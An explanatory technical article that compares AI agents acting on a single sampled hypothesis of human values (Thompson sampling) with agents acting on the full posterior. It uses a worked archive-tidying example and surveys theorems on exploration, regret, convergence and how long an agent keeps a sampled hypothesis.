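# Should AI Agents Act on One Sampled Hypothesis of Human Values or on the Full Posterior?

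## The two ways to act on uncertain values, with a worked example

An AI agent working on someone's behalf rarely has a complete account of what that person wants. Instructions leave things out, and the same past behaviour usually fits several motives. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that choose actions to earn a numerical reward, often handle this by giving the agent several candidate accounts and a probability for each. The agent can then choose an action in two ways. It can draw one candidate at random according to these probabilities and do whatever would be best if that candidate were true. Or it can score every action against all the candidates, weight the scores by probability, and take the action with the highest average. Two agents with identical beliefs can behave very differently if they use different methods. They may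 differ in how much they learn from acting, whether they stick to one course or switch between several, and how much they risk destroying something irreplaceable.

### From choices to probabilities

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and here it represents one account of what a person values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. When the designer does not know the right reward function, each candidate is a value hypothesis. The agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to these hypotheses after taking the evidence into account.

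The evidence is usually what people do. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to turn behaviour into such a posterior. Earlier methods looked for the one reward function that explained an expert's actions. Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour seldom pins down a single answer, and gave a four-state example in which the same conduct fits at least three. Their method is Bayes' rule plus a model of how people choose. The model assumes that people tend to take the better option but sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones:

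$$P(\text{choice } a \mid R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(a',R)}}$$

Here $Q(a,R)$ is the total reward the person can expect after choosing $a$, if $R$ is their true reward function and they act well from then on. The parameter $\alpha$, which *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as an inverse temperature, measures how reliably they choose. At $\alpha = 0$ their choices are random and carry no information. As $\alpha$ grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. With two options, the chance of picking the first is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the first option's $Q$ minus the second's.

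In an invented example, the owner of a digital archive has told an assistant to tidy it. Under hypothesis A the owner wants space, under B the owner wants order, and under C some of the drafts in the archive are irreplaceable. The assistant starts with a probability of one third for each. It then recalls that the owner once deleted an old folder instead of keeping it. Under A, deleting the folder was worth 2 more than keeping it. Under B it made no difference. Under C the folder had a one in a hundred chance of holding a draft worth 200, so deleting it was worth 2 less. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability that the owner would delete the folder is 0.88 under A, 0.50 under B and 0.12 under C. Multiplying each by one third and dividing by the total gives posterior probabilities of 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one decimal place.

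The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, the assumption about how carefully the owner clicks. If $\alpha$ is 5, so that the owner almost never errs, the same single choice lowers the probability of hypothesis C to about 3 in 100,000. Every rule for acting on the posterior depends on this assumption.

### The three rules in the archive

Suppose the assistant can either delete, compress or sort the old material. The payoffs are invented too.

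| Action | A: space (0.6) | B: order (0.3) | C: irreplaceable drafts (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 6 | −200 | −12.2 |
| Compress | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Sort | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |

Write $p_i$ for the probability of hypothesis $i$ and $R_i(a)$ for the payoff of action $a$ if it is true. A full-posterior agent chooses

$$a_{\text{full}} = \arg\max_a \sum_i p_i R_i(a).$$

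It compresses. Compression comes top only under C, the least likely hypothesis, but it is never far from the top and never bad.

A sampling agent draws one hypothesis $i$ with probability $p_i$ and then takes the action that maximises $R_i(a)$ alone. Its chance of taking action $a$ is therefore the total probability of the hypotheses under which $a$ is best:

$$\Pr(a) = \sum_i p_i \, \mathbb{1}\big[a = \arg\max_{a'} R_i(a')\big].$$

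The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the archive, the sampling agent deletes with probability 0.6, sorts with probability 0.3 and compresses with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 0.6 × (−12.2) + 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 7.6 = −4.61. It destroys irreplaceable drafts if C is true and it draws A. The draw is independent of which hypothesis is true, so the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%.

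The plurality rule computes the same shares and takes the action with the largest one, $\arg\max_a \Pr(a)$. Here it always deletes, so its expected value is −12.2 and its chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts is the full 10%.

Garrabrant compares the three rules in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* and shows how close the plurality rule and sampling are. Both aim at the probability that a randomly drawn hypothesis ranks the agent's action first. The plurality rule maximises the ordinary average of that probability, while sampling maximises its geometric average. In the archive example, sampling chooses probabilities $q$ for the three actions to maximise $q_{\text{delete}}^{0.6} \, q_{\text{sort}}^{0.3} \, q_{\text{compress}}^{0.1}$, which gives 0.6 for deleting, 0.3 for sorting and 0.1 for compressing. An agent that always deleted would score zero on this measure, because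 it gives no chance to the actions that are best under B or C.

The sampling and plurality rules use the size of a payoff only to find the top action under each hypothesis. If the payoff of −200 were −2,000,000, the sampling agent would still delete with probability 0.6. Garrabrant counts this indifference to size as an advantage of the plurality rule, since an improbable hypothesis cannot take over the agent's behaviour just because it assigns an enormous reward to some action. In the archive example, however, the improbable hypothesis is a warning, so ignoring the size of the payoff is dangerous. The full-posterior agent is far more sensitive to size. If A stays twice as likely as B, it gives up deletion as soon as C has a probability above 1 in 208 (just under half a percent). A probability of 0.1 is well above that threshold, but 3 in 100,000 is far below it, and with the posterior that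 came from $\alpha = 5$ the full-posterior agent deletes as well.

A sampling agent also never takes an action that isn't best under at least one hypothesis. A reader who replied to Garrabrant described a suitcase with a six-digit lock. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Each possible combination is a hypothesis, and under each one the correct guess is better than passing. So the sampling agent guesses, for an expected value barely above 1, although passing would earn 9. The same problem would arise in the archive example if sorting were worth 8 under C instead of 5. Compression would then not be best under any hypothesis, so the sampling agent would never choose it, even though it would still have the highest expected value, 7.6 against 6.8 for sorting.

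The sampling and plurality rules also depend on what counts as a single hypothesis, as Garrabrant points out for the plurality rule. Suppose the designer had merged A and C into one hypothesis, with probability 0.7, that the owner wants space and there is one chance in seven that some drafts are irreplaceable. The beliefs are the same as before, but under the merged hypothesis deleting is worth −20 on average, compressing 7.9 and sorting 5. The sampling agent now compresses with probability 0.7, sorts with probability 0.3 and never deletes, and the plurality rule compresses. The full-posterior agent does what it did before, because an average does not depend on how its terms are grouped. This seems an underrated difficulty for sampling over values. The designer cannot tell from the owner's behaviour whether "wants space" and "wants space but has precious drafts" are two hypotheses or one,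 and here merging them reduces the risk of disaster from 6% to zero.

### When the average reward function is enough

The full-posterior agent often doesn't need to carry every hypothesis through all its planning. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the agent has nothing left to learn, it can replace the posterior with a single reward function, the average over all the hypotheses weighted by their probability.

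The proof takes a few lines. Fix a policy $\pi$, and let $T^\pi$ be the table of probabilities with which that policy moves the agent from one state to the next. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes after, so $V^\pi = R + \gamma T^\pi V^\pi$, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving for the value gives

$$V^\pi(R) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R.$$

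The matrix on the right contains nothing about values. Each of its rows records how often the policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. For a fixed policy, then, value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the expected value over the posterior is the same weighted sum applied to the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(R)] = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[R].$$

The best policy for the average reward function $\bar R = \sum_i p_i R_i$ is also best in expectation over all the hypotheses. In the archive example, $\bar R$ is the last column of the table. A full-posterior assistant with one decision to make acts like an assistant that is certain the owner values deletion at −12.2, compression at 7.6 and sorting at 6.5, though no single hypothesis assigns those values. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, concludes that this policy also keeps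 expected regret as low as any fixed policy can, where regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the truly best action.

Ramachandran and Amir sample many reward functions from the posterior to estimate their average, then plan once for that average, whereas a sampling agent draws one reward function and acts on it.

The equivalence holds only if the world works the same way under every hypothesis, the payoffs share a scale, and the agent does not expect to learn more before it acts again. The scale matters because multiplying one hypothesis's payoffs by ten would shift the average.

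Without the last condition, the full-posterior agent no longer acts like a mean-reward agent, which treats the average reward as certain and ignores what it could still learn. Suppose the assistant can leave the archive alone for a day, which lowers its reward by 1, and the owner's wishes will be clear tomorrow. The full-posterior agent would then delete if A is true, sort if B is and compress if C is, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7. Subtracting 1 for the delay leaves 8.7, which is more than the 7.6 it expects from compressing today, so it waits. The mean-reward agent expects to compress tomorrow for the same 7.6, minus 1 for the delay, so it compresses now. The gap between 9.7 and 7.6 is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do because it learns something before acting. The agent can also gain this value by asking the owner.

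*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses such cases, where the agent will learn the true reward function at some later date but can learn nothing about it before then. The best plan balances expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of possible reward functions once the true one is known. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its options open even though its current actions can't teach it anything about the reward function.

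To plan fully for future learning, an agent treats the true reward function as a hidden feature of the environment. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants for people whose goals the assistant cannot see, builds on a result by Shah and colleagues that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, choosing the best assistant is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when some relevant facts are hidden. The agent plans for how its beliefs might change as well as for what might happen. Murphy illustrates how much computation this can take with a gambler choosing among $n$ slot machines over $h$ rounds. The number of distinct belief states grows like $h^{2n}$, which is about a trillion for three machines and a hundred rounds.

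Practical systems therefore take shortcuts. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) keeps a set of sampled guesses about a person's goal and plan, scores each action under every guess, and takes the action with the best weighted average. It is a full-posterior agent, but it scores actions as though all its uncertainty would disappear after the next step. This shortcut makes the calculation manageable but removes any reason to act to gain information. In the archive example, it would value waiting at 8.7 even if the agent would learn nothing tomorrow.

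### Where the sampling rule came from

Sampling one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with the full posterior. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, note that an exact search for the plan with the highest expected utility takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each of twenty steps, the search covers 6²⁰ sequences, or nearly four quadrillion. The sampling agent they describe draws one hypothesis about its environment at random and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. After the draw, it only has to solve the planning problem that an agent without any uncertainty would face.

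The idea dates from 1933, when William R. Thompson considered how to compare two medical treatments while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. He proposed that if the first treatment is better with probability $P$, a share $P$ of the next patients should receive it, rather than collecting evidence up to some threshold and then dropping the treatment that looks worse. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) explains that this rule makes the risk of a patient receiving the first treatment when the second is better equal to the risk of the reverse. The two risks add up to $2P(1-P)$.

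At $P = 0.9$ that risk is 18%, compared with 10% if everyone gets the favourite. Thompson's rule is therefore worse for the next patient, but it helps protect later patients because it never permanently drops a good treatment that had an unlucky start.

Thompson tested the rule with a machine made from a cardboard box lid and ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. Shuffling the balls and reading off their order produced choices with the probabilities the rule required. He did four runs of forty trials each, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time. The treatment that always failed came up 5, 9, 7 and 5 times.

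According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* by Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), academic researchers then largely ignored the method for decades, apart from several who reinvented it. Interest returned when two influential articles showed how well it performed in practice, and companies including Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. Modern Thompson sampling is a loop in which the agent draws a hypothesis, acts on it, observes what happens, updates the posterior and draws again. Murphy describes the version for longer tasks, in which the agent draws a complete model at the start of an episode, solves it, follows the solution to the end and only then updates. The holding period, meaning the time for which the agent keeps one drawn hypothesis, is then one episode.

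Russo and colleagues give an example that shows why people like the rule. An agent has tried two options a thousand times each, with success rates of about 0.6 and 0.4, and a third option only five times, with two successes. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate will probably stay with the first forever. A sampling agent tries the third about 18% of the time, which is the probability that it is the best, and almost never tries the second.

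Once a mean-reward agent has the average reward function, it solves just one ordinary planning problem, as a sampling agent does. In the archive example, computing that average takes nine multiplications, so sampling saves practically no computation. Sampling does save computation compared with an agent that plans for its own future learning, or when the agent is uncertain about something other than values.

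### Uncertain values and an uncertain world

Thompson took for granted that patients should recover, and was uncertain about which treatment would achieve that. Most of the modern literature, including most theorems about sampling, likewise assumes that the agent knows its goal but is uncertain about the world. In the tutorial by Russo and colleagues, the reward is "a known function that represents the agent's preferences", and Garrabrant assumes that the agent knows what it is trying to optimise.

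An agent can replace uncertain rewards with their average, but it can't do the same with uncertain transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know the rewards but not these probabilities. It illustrates the problem with a process that gives a reward of 1 per step until it stops, and continues after each step with an unknown probability $X$, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If $X$ is the same at every step, the value of the process is $1/(1-\gamma X)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, plugging in the average, $X = 0.5$, gives a value of 1.82. Averaging the value over all possible $X$ gives 2.56, because the process tends to run much longer when $X$ is close to 1.

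Benyamine and colleagues report from earlier work that finding the policy with the best average value over several fixed candidate worlds is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. The computational case for drawing one hypothesis is therefore strong when the agent is unsure how the world works, but weak when it is unsure only what people value.

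The two cases also differ in feedback, which probably matters more. The doctor in Thompson's trial sees whether the patient recovers, and that observation corrects the next draw. An assistant that deletes an archive sees the same empty folder whether A, B or C is true, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 unless the owner reacts. If the owner doesn't react, the assistant takes the risks of a random draw without the learning that justified them for Thompson. Suppose it tidies ten such archives for the same silent owner, with a fresh draw each time. If C is true, it will almost certainly delete at least once, so its overall chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts rises from 6% to nearly 10%, the chance under the plurality rule.

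## Theorems on exploration and on how long to keep a sample

Thompson accepted a higher risk for the next patient because each outcome would improve the treatment of later ones. Most of the theory of sampling is about how good this trade-off is for an agent that can see the results of its actions.

### Why sampling explores

A sampling agent takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best, so it keeps testing options it is unsure about. When it acts on a false hypothesis, the results usually differ from the prediction, and Bayes' rule lowers that hypothesis's probability. The exception is a false hypothesis whose best plan works out as predicted even though a better plan exists. The agent discovers that error only when it samples another hypothesis and does better.

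One guarantee counts mistakes, meaning rounds in which the agent picks anything other than the best action. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, proved that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other rule, however much computation the other rule uses. The proof came from an early version of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, and it settled a conjecture from 2014. For a single round the factor of two takes one line. If $q_i$ is the probability that action $i$ is best, and $q_{\max}$ is the largest of these, then the sampling agent errs with probability

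$$1-\sum_i q_i^2 \;\le\; 1-q_{\max}^2 \;=\; (1-q_{\max})(1+q_{\max}) \;\le\; 2(1-q_{\max}),$$

and $1-q_{\max}$ is the error rate of the plurality rule, the lowest possible in one round. In the archive example the two rates are 54% and 40%. The hard part is that over many rounds a rival rule might learn faster. Sellke and Valiant deal with this by induction on the number of rounds left.

Their theorem requires independent actions, meaning that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. This is rarely true when the uncertainty is about values. If the assistant learns that the owner treasures old drafts, its estimates for deleting, compressing and sorting all change. Counting mistakes also gives a badly sorted folder the same weight as a lost manuscript.

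### The price of exploring

Regret does take size into account. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly among $K$ actions, each with an unknown chance of success. The standard result, given in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is that the expected regret of Thompson sampling after $T$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) states that no rule can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 173, which is under 2% of the maximum total reward if each round gives at most 1. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) credits Agrawal and Goyal with the bounds that hold for any fixed environment, and Russo and Van Roy with those that average over the agent's prior (its probabilities before any evidence).

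The intuition for the averaged bounds starts from an identity that Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, also use. Let $M$ be the true hypothesis, $\tilde M$ the agent's draw, and $V_M(\pi)$ the value of policy $\pi$ if $M$ is true. Given the evidence so far, $M$ and $\tilde M$ have the same probability distribution. The best attainable value is therefore the same on average for both, and

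$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[V_M(\pi_M)-V_M(\pi_{\tilde M})\big]}_{\text{regret}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\tilde M}(\pi_{\tilde M})-V_M(\pi_{\tilde M})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the reward predicted under the sampled hypothesis minus the reward the agent's plan earns. On average, the agent therefore loses reward only to the extent that its plan falls short of the prediction, and it observes the shortfall. After $n$ tries of an action, the error in the agent's estimate of that action's average payoff is roughly $1/\sqrt n$. These errors add up to about $2\sqrt n$ over $n$ tries. In the worst case, the agent spreads its $T$ tries evenly over the $K$ actions, for a total of $K\times 2\sqrt{T/K}=2\sqrt{KT}$.

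Goo and Hong extend the guarantee to tasks with many steps. Their agent keeps each draw for one episode. Over $m$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, its regret grows like $\sqrt{SAH^3m}$, which is the best possible rate. Earlier proofs required either a modified algorithm or a restricted prior, such as one in which beliefs about different parts of the task are independent. Goo and Hong allow any prior, which matters here because a hypothesis about someone's values fixes many rewards at once.

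But the bound also has a second term of order $S^2AH^2$, which is large compared with the reward available in early episodes. With ten states, three actions, twenty steps per episode and a reward of at most 1 per step, the sum of the two terms falls below the total available reward only after about 8,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a bound like this guarantees little about an assistant's first few hundred jobs.

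Regret bounds show that sampling, a very simple rule, comes close to the best achievable rate. They don't show that it beats the full-posterior agent, because they compare it with someone who already knows the truth. Under the agent's own prior, no rule has lower average regret than a full-posterior agent that plans for its own learning, since minimising average regret and maximising expected reward are the same problem. For independent actions and geometric discounting (each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before), a theorem of Gittins reduces that agent's choice to picking the action with the highest index.

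### The wolves that nobody checks for

Garrabrant shows in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* how an agent that doesn't explore can stay wrong forever. One of the agent's hypotheses is almost true, but falsely predicts that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. In an example with invented numbers, a path through the woods pays 10 a day and the road pays 6. The agent gives probability 0.6 to the hypothesis with wolves, under which the path pays −100.

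The plurality rule takes the road because it is best under the likelier hypothesis. The expected-value rule also takes the road, because the path's expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −56. It would avoid the path even if the probability of wolves were only 4%. Taking the road provides no evidence about the woods, so both agents lose 4 a day indefinitely. The sampling agent takes the path with probability 0.4 each day, so it learns the truth after 2.5 days on average.

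Garrabrant's expected-value agent looks only one round ahead, so it is a mean-reward agent. A full-posterior agent that planned further would also count the value of what it could learn. Testing the path lowers its expected immediate reward by 62 (from 6 to −56) but gives it a 0.4 chance of earning 4 more on every later day. If it could survive an attack, and the attack did no harm beyond the −100, it would test the path whenever it had at least 39 further days to benefit.

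The usual fix for an agent that looks one step ahead is to add random actions. A small fixed rate of randomness will expose the false hypothesis, but the agent then wastes that share of its days forever. If the rate instead shrinks to $1/n$ on day $n$, the agent may never expose the false hypothesis. Garrabrant considers a variant in which the wolves come only on days that are powers of two. Starting from day 2, the chance that the agent never acts randomly on such a day is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29. If it never does, it follows the false hypothesis on all of those days, which may be the ones that matter most. The sampling agent has a 0.4 chance of taking the path on each of those days, so it has a 92% chance of testing the path by day 32.

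An agent that samples also stops exploring once no uncertainty about the best action remains. Whenever it takes a wrong action, every hypothesis that ranked that action above the best one loses probability relative to the true hypothesis, on average. If the best action is better by some fixed margin, a hypothesis that keeps ranking other actions above it eventually loses all its relative probability. The share of days on which the agent explores therefore falls towards zero.

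The example depends on the wolves being imaginary. If they are real, the sampling agent gets no warning on the road, and it will eventually draw the hypothesis that there are no wolves.

### Convergence in almost any environment

Garrabrant's argument is a sketch for an agent that looks one round ahead. Leike and colleagues proved a theorem for agents that plan, in a very broad setting. What happens next may depend on the entire past, the agent may see only part of its surroundings, and some mistakes may be permanent. The agent needs a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite but countable, on which the truth has a probability above zero. It then repeats two steps:

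1. Draw a hypothesis $\rho$ from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

The number $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the effective horizon, the number of steps that contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discounted future. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, it is 44 steps for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 66 for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The algorithm lets $\varepsilon_t$ shrink towards zero, so under this kind of discounting the agent keeps its draws for longer and longer. The theorem is that for every environment $\mu$ on the list,

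$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^{\text{TS}}_\mu(h_t)\big]\to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $V^*_\mu$ is the best value still attainable after it, and $V^{\text{TS}}_\mu$ is the value of continuing with Thompson sampling. The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. There is no rate attached, and with assumptions this weak there probably can't be.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an informal reason. Some hypotheses lead to a policy that is nearly optimal in the real world, and drawing one does no harm. Others predict higher rewards than the real world can deliver, so acting on them brings disappointing rewards that count against them. The rest predict rewards that are too low. The agent may learn nothing while acting on one of those, but whenever it draws a nearly optimal hypothesis, it sees better rewards than they predict,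 which also counts against them. It keeps drawing nearly optimal hypotheses because the true hypothesis is one of them and its probability does not fall to zero.

Chance complicates this, since a good hypothesis can have a run of bad luck. The actual proof goes another way:

1. The posterior settles down. An agent can't predict the direction in which its own beliefs will move, and a sequence of probabilities with that property (a martingale) converges. Eventually a finite set of hypotheses holds nearly all the probability, and none of them fades to zero.
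2. These survivors come to agree about what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour, because lasting disagreement would keep moving the posterior.
3. The agent's actual behaviour includes following each survivor's best policy with some minimum probability. If $w$ is the smallest probability that any survivor has, their disagreement about the results of one survivor's policy is at most $1/w^2$ times their disagreement about the agent's behaviour as a whole. (The square covers stretches of time that span two draws.) So this disagreement vanishes too.
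4. Let $\mu$ be the truth and $\rho$ the draw. The best policy for $\mu$ is worth almost as much under $\rho$ as under $\mu$. The best policy for $\rho$ is worth at least that much under $\rho$, and almost the same in the real world. So the agent's policy is nearly optimal.

Random draws are useful in the third step because a full-posterior agent may never follow the policies that are optimal under its less likely hypotheses. If it never does, its hypotheses can keep giving different predictions about the results of those policies forever.

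Convergence in mean still permits bad stretches, as long as they become improbable. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall to vanish with probability 1, and Leike and colleagues show that their agent does not meet this standard. In their counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of ½ at every step, and a two-step detour gives none. Under each of infinitely many hypotheses, the detour starts leading to a higher reward after some date, but in reality it never does. The agent can't rule out every future date, so it keeps trying the detour, but less and less often. Halfway through, turning back would be better, but the agent continues because it is still following the hypothesis it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, its shortfall at that point is at least 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this happens infinitely often.

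A weaker standard requires only that the average shortfall over time go to zero with probability 1. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists Thompson sampling as meeting it. But it cites the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues, which explicitly leaves the question open, so the claim needs a proof from elsewhere. The 2020 paper also describes an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more and achieves the strong form under geometric discounting.

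All these standards compare the agent with the best it can do from its current situation, so an agent in a trap can satisfy them perfectly. Leike and colleagues must also assume that the agent can recover from mistakes before they can bound its regret.

### An agent that rationally stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent, meaning a full-posterior agent that plans for everything it might learn, does not generally converge in this way. Orseau proved this and called the reason the "good enough effect". At some point, by the agent's own estimate, its current strategy is good enough that exploring further would lose more than it is likely to gain.

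Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to the risky action always giving 0, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$, so step 0 has probability ¼. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step forever has a value of 0.5.

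The risky action is worth trying at step 0. With probability ¼ it yields 1 at every step. Otherwise the agent gets nothing at step 0 and then returns to the safe action, for a total value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying the risky action is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, compared with ½ for "never", so the probability of "never" is now 102/103. Even if the risky action were sure to pay immediately in all the remaining cases, another attempt would be worth at most

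$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Taking the safe action reveals nothing new, so the calculation comes out the same way at every later step and the agent never tries again. If the true starting step was 150, it misses half the available reward for the rest of its existence.

A sampling agent with the same beliefs would eventually find out. At step 150 it assigns a combined probability of about 0.3% to starting steps between 101 and 150, and if it samples one of these, it tries the risky action again. That probability rises towards 1/103 over time, so the agent is certain to make another attempt. A failure at step 1,000 would lower the limit to 1/1,003, so the attempts become rare but never stop.

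Both agents are working correctly, and the two results are compatible, because the agents meet different standards. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes expected discounted reward, averaged over the hypotheses by their probability. This one gave a starting step of exactly 150 a prior probability of about 1 in 46,000, so it gives its losses in that case very little weight. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually succeed in every environment on the list, however improbable, but there is no limit on how long it can take. The sampling agent's late attempts reduce its expected reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent loses half the reward in some possible worlds because it refuses to make them.

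Meeting the asymptotic standard can require giving up a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among one safe action and $n$ others, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. Suppose $n=100$ and the safe action gives 0.99. A sampling agent never takes the safe action, just as it never passes on the suitcase lock. It tries about fifty of the others before finding the right one, then needs roughly 5,000 more steps to make up the loss at 0.01 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe action from the start.

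However, Leike proves that a bad prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent behave terribly and never collect the evidence that would correct the prior. This seems a serious worry when the agent is learning values, since nobody knows how to write down a good prior over what people want. The worry is less serious if there are finitely many states, the agent can always get back to each of them, and its effective horizon keeps growing, because the Bayes-optimal agent is then strongly asymptotically optimal too.

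### How long to keep a draw

Sampling explores well over many steps only if the agent keeps its sample long enough to finish the plan it began. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for taking several steps that are uninformative or lower the agent's reward to reach a place where it can learn something. The paper's example is a boat that starts in the top left corner of an $N\times N$ grid. Every move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. The boat can open the chest only by moving right $N$ times in a row, and those moves together reduce its reward by 0.01.

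In a version with $N=10$ where the agent already knows how to steer, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Expected episodes until the chest is open |
|---|---|
| Mean-reward agent | never opens it |
| Random moves | 1,024 |
| Sampling, new draw at every step | 1,024 |
| Sampling, one draw per episode | 2 |
| Full-posterior agent with later episodes to come | 1 |

The mean-reward agent averages treasure and bomb to zero, so it expects only the penalty for getting to the chest. The agent that redraws at every step must draw treasure ten times in a row, which has probability 1 in 1,024, because if it draws the bomb it turns left and can no longer reach the chest in that episode. An agent that draws once per episode needs to draw treasure only once. The full-posterior agent goes to the chest immediately, since an expected loss of 0.01 gives it an even chance of earning 0.99 in every later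 episode.

With $N=50$, random moves need about a quadrillion episodes. In the original version, the agent must also learn which control steers right at each square. Osband and colleagues calculate that an agent drawing one sample per episode then finds the best policy within about $2N$ episodes. They note that a 1998 proposal drew a new sample at every step and so did not explore deeply. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) had already used a long chain of states to show that random actions need exponentially many episodes.

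Strens proposed the rule of one draw per episode in 2000 and also suggested tying the holding period to how many steps ahead the agent needs to plan. Leike and colleagues follow that suggestion by using their effective horizon as the holding period. For tasks with no natural episodes, *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes the standard method as imposing artificial ones. Several rules set their length. One starts a new draw when the current holding period outlasts the previous one, or when the agent has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. Another doubles the holding period each time.

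Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, replace such rules with random redrawing. At each step the agent redraws with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor it plans with, so it keeps a draw for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. For a run of $T$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they set this average to $\sqrt{T/(SA)}$ and prove that regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$. In a chain of six states with two actions, the average would be about 91 steps for a run of 100,000 steps. They tested the method on such a chain, with a reward of 0.005 at the left end and 1 at the right. Over fifty simulated runs, it did about as well as the rule that counts tries and much better than doubling.

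An agent can also lose reward by keeping a draw. In the example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent that draws a hypothesis whose starting step has already passed tries the risky action, gets 0, and so refutes the hypothesis at once. Under the algorithm of Leike and colleagues, it still follows that hypothesis until the holding period ends. With a holding period of 44 steps, it loses 22 units of reward, even though one step was enough to refute the hypothesis. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step could achieve the strong form of convergence, given strong assumptions about discounting, but Leike adds that it would be very inefficient in practice. A sensible design would probably let the agent drop a draw once the evidence has refuted it, but the theorems above don't cover that variant.

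### When the agent cannot see its reward

Most of these guarantees depend on feedback about what the agent is trying to achieve. Garrabrant assumes that high-quality feedback is available and calls this "a substantial philosophical assumption". Xu and colleagues assume the reward function is known. Goo and Hong allow it to be unknown, but their agent observes a reward at every step, as Leike and colleagues' agent does. The archive assistant observes no reward unless its owner reacts.

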